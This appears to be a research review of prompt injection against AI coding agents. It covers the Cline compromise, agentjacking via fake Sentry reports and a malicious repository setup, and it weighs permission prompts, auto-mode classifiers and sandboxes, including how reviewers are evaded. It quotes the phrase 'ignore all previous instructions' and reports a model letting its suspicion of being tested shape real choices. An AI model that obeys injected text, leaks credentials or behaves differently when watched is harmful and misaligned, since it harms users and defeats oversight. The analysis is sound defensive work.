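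Agents may also behave differently because they can tell that they are in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's graders found signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5. The audit wasn't about injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic explains little about how the awareness changes what the model does. In an injection test, a model that suspects it is being tested is probably more likely to look for planted instructions. If so, attack success rates from tests are too low, by an unknown amount.

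### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted when it reported the near-zero results for Opus 5. The argument for that view doesn't depend on any particular model's weaknesses.

A project's guide for contributors might ask people to upload their test logs to a certain server. A developer who tells an agent to follow the guide wants the logs uploaded. If an attacker edits the guide to change the server's address, the instruction is still polite and relevant, and nothing in its wording is suspicious. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the instruction and who owns the server, and the text doesn't show either. A filter that reads only the text must treat both versions alike, so it either blocks the legitimate instruction or lets the malicious one through.

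Crude injections, such as a note telling all AI assistants to ignore their previous instructions, don't have this property. They look out of place in any document, and models have become very good at detecting them. Low attack success rates may partly reflect a high share of crude attacks in the test. As models improve, the attacks that still work should look more and more like ordinary requests.

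A defence can judge the action rather than the text, using facts that the text doesn't contain. For instance, auto mode checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to an outside party, however plausible the request. Anthropic also says auto mode separately checks incoming content, so an attack has to get past both checks.

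This reply works well where a reviewer can recognise the harmful action by its destination or effect, but less well where the harmful action looks the same as a legitimate one. For example, installing a software library that a project requires is routine, and the command is the same even if an attacker controls the library. To tell the difference, a reviewer would need to know something about the library that nobody has yet discovered. Adding a second layer of checking also helps less than it might appear to, because a request that seems ordinary to the first layer may seem ordinary to the second.

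Another approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. Willison has long warned of a "lethal trifecta", meaning an agent that can read private data, takes in content from strangers and can send information out. An agent that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data to an attacker, even if an injection succeeds. An Anthropic employee suggested on Twitter that the August announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison, who worries more about injection than about agents' accidents, replied that he would love to believe it.

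The two sides disagree less than the word "solved" suggests. Those who doubt that a solution exists want a guarantee that attacks will fail, while Anthropic's figures measure how often attacks succeed. A 0.2% success rate for strong attacks is a large improvement on 4.7% and will spare many users real harm, but a defense with that rate still should not be relied on where a single successful attack would be disastrous.

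However, the argument doesn't support permission prompts. If the model can't tell a plausible injected instruction from a legitimate one by its wording, a user who sees only the resulting command is even less able to, because the model has read the document. The user might know that the project's server has a different address, but most users who ask an agent to follow a guide haven't read the guide.

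### From a success rate to a number of attacks

In attack tests, unlike in usage records, the investigator knows which instructions are attacks. The investigator also decides how many there are, so the tests can't show how often attacks happen. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use. Estimating that risk would require multiplying the percentages by the number of planted instructions that agents meet in ordinary work, which nobody has measured.

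Khodayari and colleagues found known injection phrases on about one web page in 124,000. If an agent read pages at random, and those injections were as effective as Trajectory Labs' attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol under Full Access would follow a planted instruction roughly once in 650,000 pages, and the Claude models in bypass mode roughly once in 134 million. Neither assumption is true. These estimates are too high in that a current model would ignore many of the instructions on real pages. But they also leave out that agents don't read pages at random, and a competent attacker puts the text where agents are likely to find it, such as in a popular code library, which makes the real rate higher.

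An injected instruction that the agent ignores never leads to a permission prompt. A more resistant model therefore lowers the share of prompts that come from attacks, even if attackers try just as often. This makes the approval rate even less informative about attacks. Greater resistance also makes the user's job harder, because the injected commands that reach a prompt are rarer and come from instructions plausible enough that the model followed them.

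## Reported attacks through repositories, web pages and tool outputs

Public reports of attacks offer some evidence on two questions that attack tests can't answer: how often people outside a laboratory plant instructions for agents, and what they hope to gain. Most describe demonstrations by security researchers, and a few describe attempts by real attackers. The best-documented case with victims involves Cline, an open-source coding agent.

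### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) on the project's GitHub page. The agent was a version of Claude Code that runs unattended on GitHub's servers. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it was allowed to run commands.

Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days and describes it in *Clinejection*. An instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions and steal its credentials, which could also be used to publish the normal versions. The injection worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project.

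Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, including by messaging its chief executive. After nearly six weeks without a substantive reply, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day.

By then someone else had probably exploited it. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm grith.ai, which found that on 28 January an attacker had opened an issue whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly publishing process failed, and Khan recognised the way it failed as a trace of Khan's own publicly available testing tool. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker had come across Khan's test before Khan published it. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but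 says this is not proven. Later accounts treat it as established, and the dates are consistent with it.

On 10 February, someone anonymously emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, checked every release since 21 December and found nothing unauthorised. However, it had deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

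The unauthorised version left Cline unchanged but installed OpenClaw alongside it, an autonomous agent with wide access to the computer it runs on. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes grith.ai's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because developers can download a package more than once and automated systems also download packages. Many people install OpenClaw on purpose, and Willison (2026) was thankful that the attacker had done nothing more dangerous. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver a program that stole passwords.

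The agent followed the attacker's instruction and ran the first command without a permission prompt because nobody was supervising it. A maintainer who saw the command might have wondered why an agent that sorts issues needed to install software. But approving the agent's commands would have taken maintainers much of the time it was meant to save.

Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but the attacker could apparently use the stolen credential to publish straight to npm without that approval. The people who installed the new version had decided to install Cline and had no reason to expect a second program. Even a complete record of how developers answer permission prompts would therefore not include this attack.

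### Other attacks through repositories

Microsoft (2026) found another weakness in the version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub's servers. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from secrets such as the key used to bill its use of Claude, but not the separate tool the agent uses to read files. As with Cline, the agent was running unattended. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers planted an instruction that made the agent read the key and disclose it. They told Anthropic on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked the attack on 5 May.

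Microsoft's researchers began investigating after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, someone posted what looked like a request to add diagnostics to a project's documentation. An AI bot prepared the change, which included invisible code that would have stolen the login sessions of people who visited the documentation site. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the person was using it to test what worked. Microsoft reports no victims.

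The bot could only propose the change, so a maintainer or an automated process still had to accept it. Maintainers seem to review such proposals more critically than developers review permission prompts. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers approved about a third of agents' pull requests. The code would have been invisible on the finished page, but a maintainer who read the proposed change line by line could have seen it.

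On 25 June, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), researchers at Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, which demonstrates an attack on Claude Code. A developer asks the agent to set up a normal-looking project, and by the end of the setup the attacker has remote control of the developer's computer, with all the developer's rights. The malicious code arrives only during the setup and is not in the repository, so neither the agent nor a human reviewer can read it beforehand.

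eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) includes no response from Anthropic. It recommends several protections, one of which is human approval for shell commands. In this demonstration, however, a permission prompt would have shown a setup command that the project itself suggested. A developer who then inspected the project's files could at most have noticed that the setup ran something from outside.

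### Monitoring and project-management tools

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. It accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which companies routinely include in their websites' code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company calls "agentjacking", in which a fake error report reaches a developer's coding agent through Sentry. When the developer asks the agent to fix the latest errors, the agent mistakes the attacker's text for Sentry's own advice and runs the attacker's code. A real attacker could have used this to steal cloud credentials and GitHub tokens.

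According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet got agents at over 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, to run its test code. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys could be used to submit a fake error report. Many of them may not be vulnerable, because the attack also requires a developer to have connected an agent to Sentry and to ask it to fix errors.

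Tenet writes that the attack needed no user interaction "beyond the developer's normal workflow". Some developers normally approve commands, while others use bypass mode or a broad allow rule, so it is unclear from Tenet's summary whether approval prompts appeared at those companies. If they did and developers approved them, the test is some of the best evidence available that people approve injected commands in real work. If no prompts appeared, the test provides no evidence about how well people review commands.

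Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific text. An adaptive attacker could get past the filter by using different wording. But Sentry's position is reasonable, since a service that collects errors from strangers' browsers has to accept text from strangers.

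*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reported a similar problem in Microsoft's service for managing code and projects. Hidden instructions there could make a coding agent use the developer's permissions to retrieve sensitive data. Any approval prompt would show the agent requesting data the developer is allowed to see, which may not look suspicious.

### Instructions found on live web pages

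Web pages are the only channel for which researchers have published large counts. Khodayari and colleagues used a list of 3,963 phrases, and about half of the matches were real instructions to AI systems. The rest were harmless text such as tutorials about prompt injection. Besides the public web archive, they used two search engines for internet-connected machines. In total they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and counted some of them under more than one:

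| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The top row includes 157 instructions to run a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database. Together with the 13 attempts to steal data, they make up about 1% of the total. Even if all 170 had come from the web archive, they would be on only about one in eight million of the addresses searched. Khodayari and colleagues think they mainly target customer-support agents, not coding agents.

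Website operators had planted 78% of the instructions on their own sites. Many of these aren't attacks in the usual sense. For example, a site owner who tells visiting bots to produce random numbers is probably trying to annoy companies that copy the site's content, not to steal passwords.

Google found a similar mix in its survey of public web pages. It searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or notes meant to guide AI systems or keep them away. The few attempts to steal data were less sophisticated than attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete all the user's files, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google reported a 32% rise in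 malicious instructions but published no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that 14.2% of the injections in the company's monitoring data were meant to destroy data, while 28.6% were meant only to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. The report includes 12 examples from live websites. One was an instruction for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account, and another was an instruction to buy running shoes.

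Unit 42 rated severity by what an injection's author seemed to want, because it had little information about which injections worked. A hidden instruction for AI systems to delete their databases therefore counts as critical, even if it is a joke on a personal website and no agent has ever obeyed it. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system. Unit 42 also published percentages without a total, so readers can't convert its 14.2% into a number of pages.

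The searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues probably missed the most dangerous injections. Searching for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" finds crude attacks, which current models resist best, but misses a project guide in which an attacker has changed a server address. The low counts are good evidence that crude attacks on coding agents are rare on the web, but much weaker evidence that well-disguised ones are rare.

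Some attackers on the web are clearly trying to make money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In one, the attackers disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and in the other they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers also raised their pages in search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. The fake documentation is particularly relevant to coding agents, which often look things up while they work.

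The damage a page can do depends on what the agent reading it can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint who considers an AI browser low-risk if it can only summarise pages. A coding agent that reads the same page can usually also run commands.

### Would a permission prompt have caught these attacks?

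Most of the attacks on coding agents aimed to steal credentials or run foreign code. Permission prompts exist in large part to prevent such actions, which is an argument in their favor. But a prompt can help only if it appears and what it shows gives the user some reason to refuse.

| Case | What the attacker wanted or could gain | Whether a person would be asked | What that person would see |
|---|---|---|---|
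| Cline | Credentials for publishing software | No | Nothing |
| Claude Code on GitHub's servers (Microsoft) | The key for using Claude | No | Nothing |
| Documentation bot (Microsoft) | Visitors' login sessions | Yes, if a maintainer reviews the change | A documentation change that includes hidden code |
| Project setup (Hall and Engelbrecht) | Control of the computer | Yes, in Manual mode, unless an allow rule applies | A routine setup command |
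| Agentjacking (Tenet Security) | Cloud credentials and GitHub tokens | Yes, in Manual mode, unless an allow rule applies | A command presented as the fix for an error |

In the last two cases, the agent would have asked for approval only to set up a project or fix an error, without showing that this step led to the theft of the developer's passwords. Players of scalex.dev's game approved about half of the commands that hid their danger in this way. A careful developer would probably have had a better chance of noticing Tenet's attack than the other one, because the command ran an unfamiliar package. Still, developers install unfamiliar packages quite often, and Sentry appeared to recommend this one.

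An approval prompt would work much better against the cruder instructions on web pages. Most users would presumably refuse a command to delete all their files, and the game's players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. But current models ignore most crude injections, so the attacks that prompts seem most effective against rarely lead to one.

These cases may make approval prompts look less effective than they are, though. Security researchers look for attacks that get past existing defences, because those are the most useful to publish. The cases also mostly leave out commands that people refused, as users' own reports of harm do, so they can't show what share of all attacks a prompt would stop.

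What an unattended agent can do matters more than the choice between a permission prompt and an automated reviewer. Khan advised Cline to limit its issue-sorting agent to reading files and using a few necessary GitHub commands. With those limits, an attacker could still have misled the agent but would have had much more trouble running code through it.

### Why the number of reports reveals little

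Estimating risk from a count of public reports would require knowing how many planted instructions agents encountered and how many of those succeeded. Neither number is available for coding agents in ordinary use.

The number of demonstrations depends largely on how hard researchers are looking. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published one vulnerability report a day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the products he had covered by mid-August, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. A chart of published vulnerabilities would show a peak that month even if attackers had done nothing unusual. Rehberger's reports are strong evidence that many products were vulnerable, but they provide hardly any evidence of how often someone attacked their users.

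News coverage can also make a demonstration look like an attack. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and its full title ends with "to Compromise Developer Machines". The entry's text describes the demonstration by Hall and Engelbrecht, but anyone counting incidents by title would probably record an attack with victims. Several outlets covered Tenet's test, so a count of articles would include it more than once.

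The small number of known victims is equally weak evidence that agents are safe. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, then by the rule of three there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 successful attacks became known. The 1% is an assumption, but a low figure is plausible for stolen credentials because their owners may never notice the theft.

The Cline attack became public partly because the attacker made it easy to notice. Someone had apparently obtained the credentials by early February, but Cline's first audit found nothing wrong because nobody had yet used them to publish anything. The attacker then installed a well-known program on other people's computers, where the owners could see it. An attacker who quietly copied passwords might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and the attack would then be missing from the count of known incidents with victims.

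## Tests of automated reviewers and sandboxes as replacements for prompts

Anthropic's paid testers missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so a replacement doesn't have to be very good to beat permission prompts. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. In other tests, its miss rate has ranged from 5.7% to 81%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what counted as dangerous.

### How auto mode decides

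Auto mode checks only some actions. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, Claude Code needs no check to read or search files, run commands that a narrow allow rule covers, or edit files inside the project's folder. Anthropic exempts those edits because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks other shell commands, web requests and actions through outside tools.

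A separate scan checks the files, web pages and tool outputs that the agent reads. If any text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the scan adds a warning but leaves the text in place, so the agent may still follow it. The classifier then judges the agent's proposed action. It starts with a fast yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that check flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

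The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps injected text from reaching the classifier directly. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside server "for validation", the agent may try to comply, but the classifier receives only the user's request and the command that would send the passwords. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

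An attacker can still influence the decision through the action itself. If an injected instruction leads to a routine-looking setup command, the classifier has little more information than a user who reads the same command in a prompt. The classifier also misses useful facts because it doesn't see tool outputs. For example, when a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the agent may have found that number in a list of jobs and their owners, which the classifier never receives. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect against injection.

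The design also assumes that the user's messages express the user's own wishes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026, before auto mode's release, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Auto mode now has a rule against ever approving such a transfer. But where no fixed rule applies, a classifier that compares actions with the user's request will find that they match, because the attacker wrote the request that called for them.

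### What the miss rates measure

Anthropic's March results cover three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rates by omitting the step, but that would have blocked one ordinary action in 12 and interrupted a lot of legitimate work.

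The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might also be more likely to miss those. The set also can't show whether people or the classifier do better, because people's refusals helped create it.

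The synthetic thefts were probably easier to judge. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user asked for, but whether the agent may delete a branch depends on what the user wanted.

OpenAI's results for Auto-review also depend on which cases count. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. The catch rate fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They write that Auto-review allowed most of the additional cases it missed because it rated the harm as too minor to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. OpenAI's own attackers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

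The false alarm rate has a different limitation, which is that a reviewer could reduce it to zero by approving every action. A high approval rate in ordinary use therefore reveals very little about whether a person or a classifier would stop attacks. Auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% means that the classifier approved 99.6% of actions in ordinary work by Anthropic's employees. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved themselves. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so if a high approval rate were enough to show that a reviewer isn't paying attention, it would count against the classifiers even more than against the users.

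The same problem affects a figure in Anthropic's August announcement. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the blocks at Gusto prevented real harm or were nearly all false alarms.

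### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some of the attacks stole data, and others caused a broad range of failures or safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

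Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, these changes would have brought their miss rate to just under 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

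Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. But in the announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt to revise the attacks against the strengthened classifier, so a determined attacker might do better than Apollo's second set did. Anthropic also doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, which makes the improvement hard to judge, because a classifier can miss fewer attacks just by blocking more.

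### Why an independent test found a miss rate of 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, in an environment where a colleague's jobs had very similar names. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model labelled each one as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

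Of the 142 unauthorised actions, auto mode let through 115, or 81%. But 51 of those 115 were edits to files in the project's folder, which auto mode doesn't check. Often the agent couldn't find the usual program for deleting stored files, so it edited the project's list of them instead. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it, or 70%.

The classifier blocked 30% of unauthorised actions but also 32% of the authorised actions it checked, so it could barely tell the two apart on these requests. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% in bypass mode.

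This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues emphasise. As an invented example, suppose a classifier misses 5% of blatant dangers and 80% of mistakes about whose job or file the agent may touch. It will miss 17% overall in a test where 16 of every 100 dangerous actions are mistakes of this kind, and 80% in a test where all of them are. One classifier could therefore produce both results without either test being wrong.

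In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Qwen Code, a Chinese agent, missed 28 of 35. The three agents chose different actions, so these results are a poor guide to which reviewer is best.

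Yang and colleagues then found that in 132 of the 143 cases, neither the user's request nor any tool output stated the rule the agent had broken. Ji and colleagues had described their labels as a mechanical application of each request's limits, but the reviewers often had to guess what those limits were. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell.

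Stating the rules helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it cut misses from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, the same change raised the number of harmless actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

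A person might do better than a classifier in these cases. Users generally know which jobs are their own, even if they never write it down, and a prompt lets them use that knowledge. Neither study tested people. Anthropic's paid testers lacked this advantage because the project wasn't theirs. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

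Neither study measured how well the reviewers stop injected commands. Ji and colleagues did not test injection. Yang and colleagues ran 732 sessions that contained planted instructions, but none led to an unauthorised action for a reviewer to catch. Those sessions therefore gave only false alarm rates on the users' legitimate tasks, which were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. The rate for Claude Code is about 30 times the 0.4% that Anthropic found in its employees' work, so false alarm rates depend on the choice of test as much as miss rates do.

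### The case for sandboxes

When Anthropic released auto mode in March, Willison was unconvinced by any AI-based protection against injection because such protections are "non-deterministic by nature". Yang and colleagues found this kind of variation in Claude Code's classifier. They submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. An attacker whose command fails once may therefore succeed with the same command later.

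Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections, which can limit an attack without recognising it. In August, he accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but described an attack that he thought no version of it could stop. A project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before the tests. The command looks like part of the job, and neither a classifier nor a person can tell from its text what the helper will do. In a sandbox that contains no passwords and allows no outside connections, the helper could still run, but it couldn't steal passwords or send data out.

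Anthropic objects that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A developer might want an agent to install libraries, query a company database and upload code to GitHub. Each task requires an opening in the sandbox, which an attacker can try to use.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers to function, so its sandbox allowed those connections. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a planted file could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox correctly applied its rules, which permitted the upload. Anthropic has since added a check that rejects requests from any account other than the user's.

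Other failures occurred before any protection applied. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code as soon as someone opened it. Users can rarely discover such weaknesses. In a post linking to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Willison complained that most sandbox products lack the detailed documentation people need to judge how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic for supplying it.

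Anthropic and Willison agree more than this debate suggests. In its account, Anthropic recommends first limiting what an agent can reach and then influencing its behaviour, and it describes auto mode as one layer of protection "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Anthropic and Willison still disagree, mostly about defaults, which matter because most users never change them. Willison wants the sandbox to be the default, whereas Anthropic chose the classifier.

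### What a sandbox does to the prompts

Anthropic reported in 2025 that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking. In the earlier example, that would cut the time a user spends answering prompts from 13.9 hours to 2.2. If the one attack still produced a prompt and the user still had a one in seven chance of catching it, answering the prompts would be worthwhile if an attack did harm equivalent to more than about 16 hours of the user's time, down from 97. Each remaining prompt would also be more likely to matter, and people might read them more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

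The 84% measures how much less often the agent interrupts people, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. In Claude Code, a separate process decides whether each command has to run in the sandbox. This process is itself outside the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that a tired user's approval or a persuasive injection can let a command run outside the sandbox too.

Codex replaces the person at that boundary with a model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer of exceptions changes. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four and asks the user about the remaining three, whereas with manual approval the user would have had to answer all 720.

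Trajectory Labs found a lower attack success rate under Auto-review than under Full Access, which turns off both the sandbox and the reviewer. The difference therefore reflects their combined effect, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

Combining two safeguards helps most when they fail in different cases. If a classifier and a sandbox each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. Auto mode and a typical sandbox share at least one weakness, because both let the agent edit files in the project's folder. The 51 unauthorised edits in Ji and colleagues' test would probably have passed both.

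### Asking people less often

Some researchers want to improve human review instead of replacing it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. By their count, none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to depend on people. That argument is weaker now, because auto mode, which Anthropic had released the month before, has become the default in Claude Code.

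Wang and colleagues' better argument is that a request often leaves out facts that determine whether an action is acceptable, and no model can work out facts it doesn't have. This argument doesn't depend on what companies do, and the 132 actions that broke unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' study strongly support it. But it doesn't follow that users should approve every command, since they could instead state the rules once at the start. Wang and colleagues themselves consider the current prompts badly designed.

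Turan treats human attention as a limited resource that a product should use where it does the most good. In the simulation of a tiring reviewer, the safest policy sent 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer, depending on how many the reviewer could handle before tiring. Most of the simulated actions deserved a check, so these percentages are much too high for ordinary work.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Under a policy that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that referred 26%, it always failed until the attacker used about 100. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. Referring fewer actions therefore delays this attack but doesn't prevent it.

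Turan used no human subjects, and even measured how much reviewers disagree about risk using three AI personas. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, so real users may gain much less from seeing fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, which did use people, fewer prompts brought no improvement.

### Showing what a command does

A reviewer may need better information more than extra time. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection. It then writes a short report of the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the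 reviewer approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy.

To test this, Wu, Chen and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys files. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The rate was 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper, which blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins. On a separate set of 682 tasks, in which the danger was often easier to see, the rates were 19.7% without a reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

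The report mainly helped the reviewer avoid false alarms. Without it, the same reviewing model reduced harm in the first set to 17.6%, but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It often blocked commands whose effects it couldn't see, whether they were harmful or not.

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so they tested Anthropic's design but not the product its customers use. They also didn't test Caper against an adaptive attacker. A malicious program could detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until later, or spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. When a command has to use the network, the report can list the address it tried to reach, but the reviewer still has to determine whether to trust that address.

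These tests used a language model as the reviewer, and no person read the reports. The reports might help people, since they would show what a script with an ordinary name does. But players of scalex.dev's game often approved such scripts even when the harmful contents appeared just above the prompt.

Few studies have tested new kinds of permission prompt on people. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared an interface called ConLeash with another interface in a study of 16 participants. Participants also wrote limits in plain language for ConLeash to enforce. Each person completed three tasks with each interface, and the agent exceeded its permissions in four of the six tasks. Because violations were so frequent in a 40-minute session, the comparison can show whether people understand their options, but not whether they would still pay attention after hundreds of harmless prompts.

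### How the evidence compares

| Safeguard | Tested against | Tested by | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | Clearly dangerous planted commands; threats in a game | Anthropic; scalex.dev | Disguised injected commands in people's own projects |
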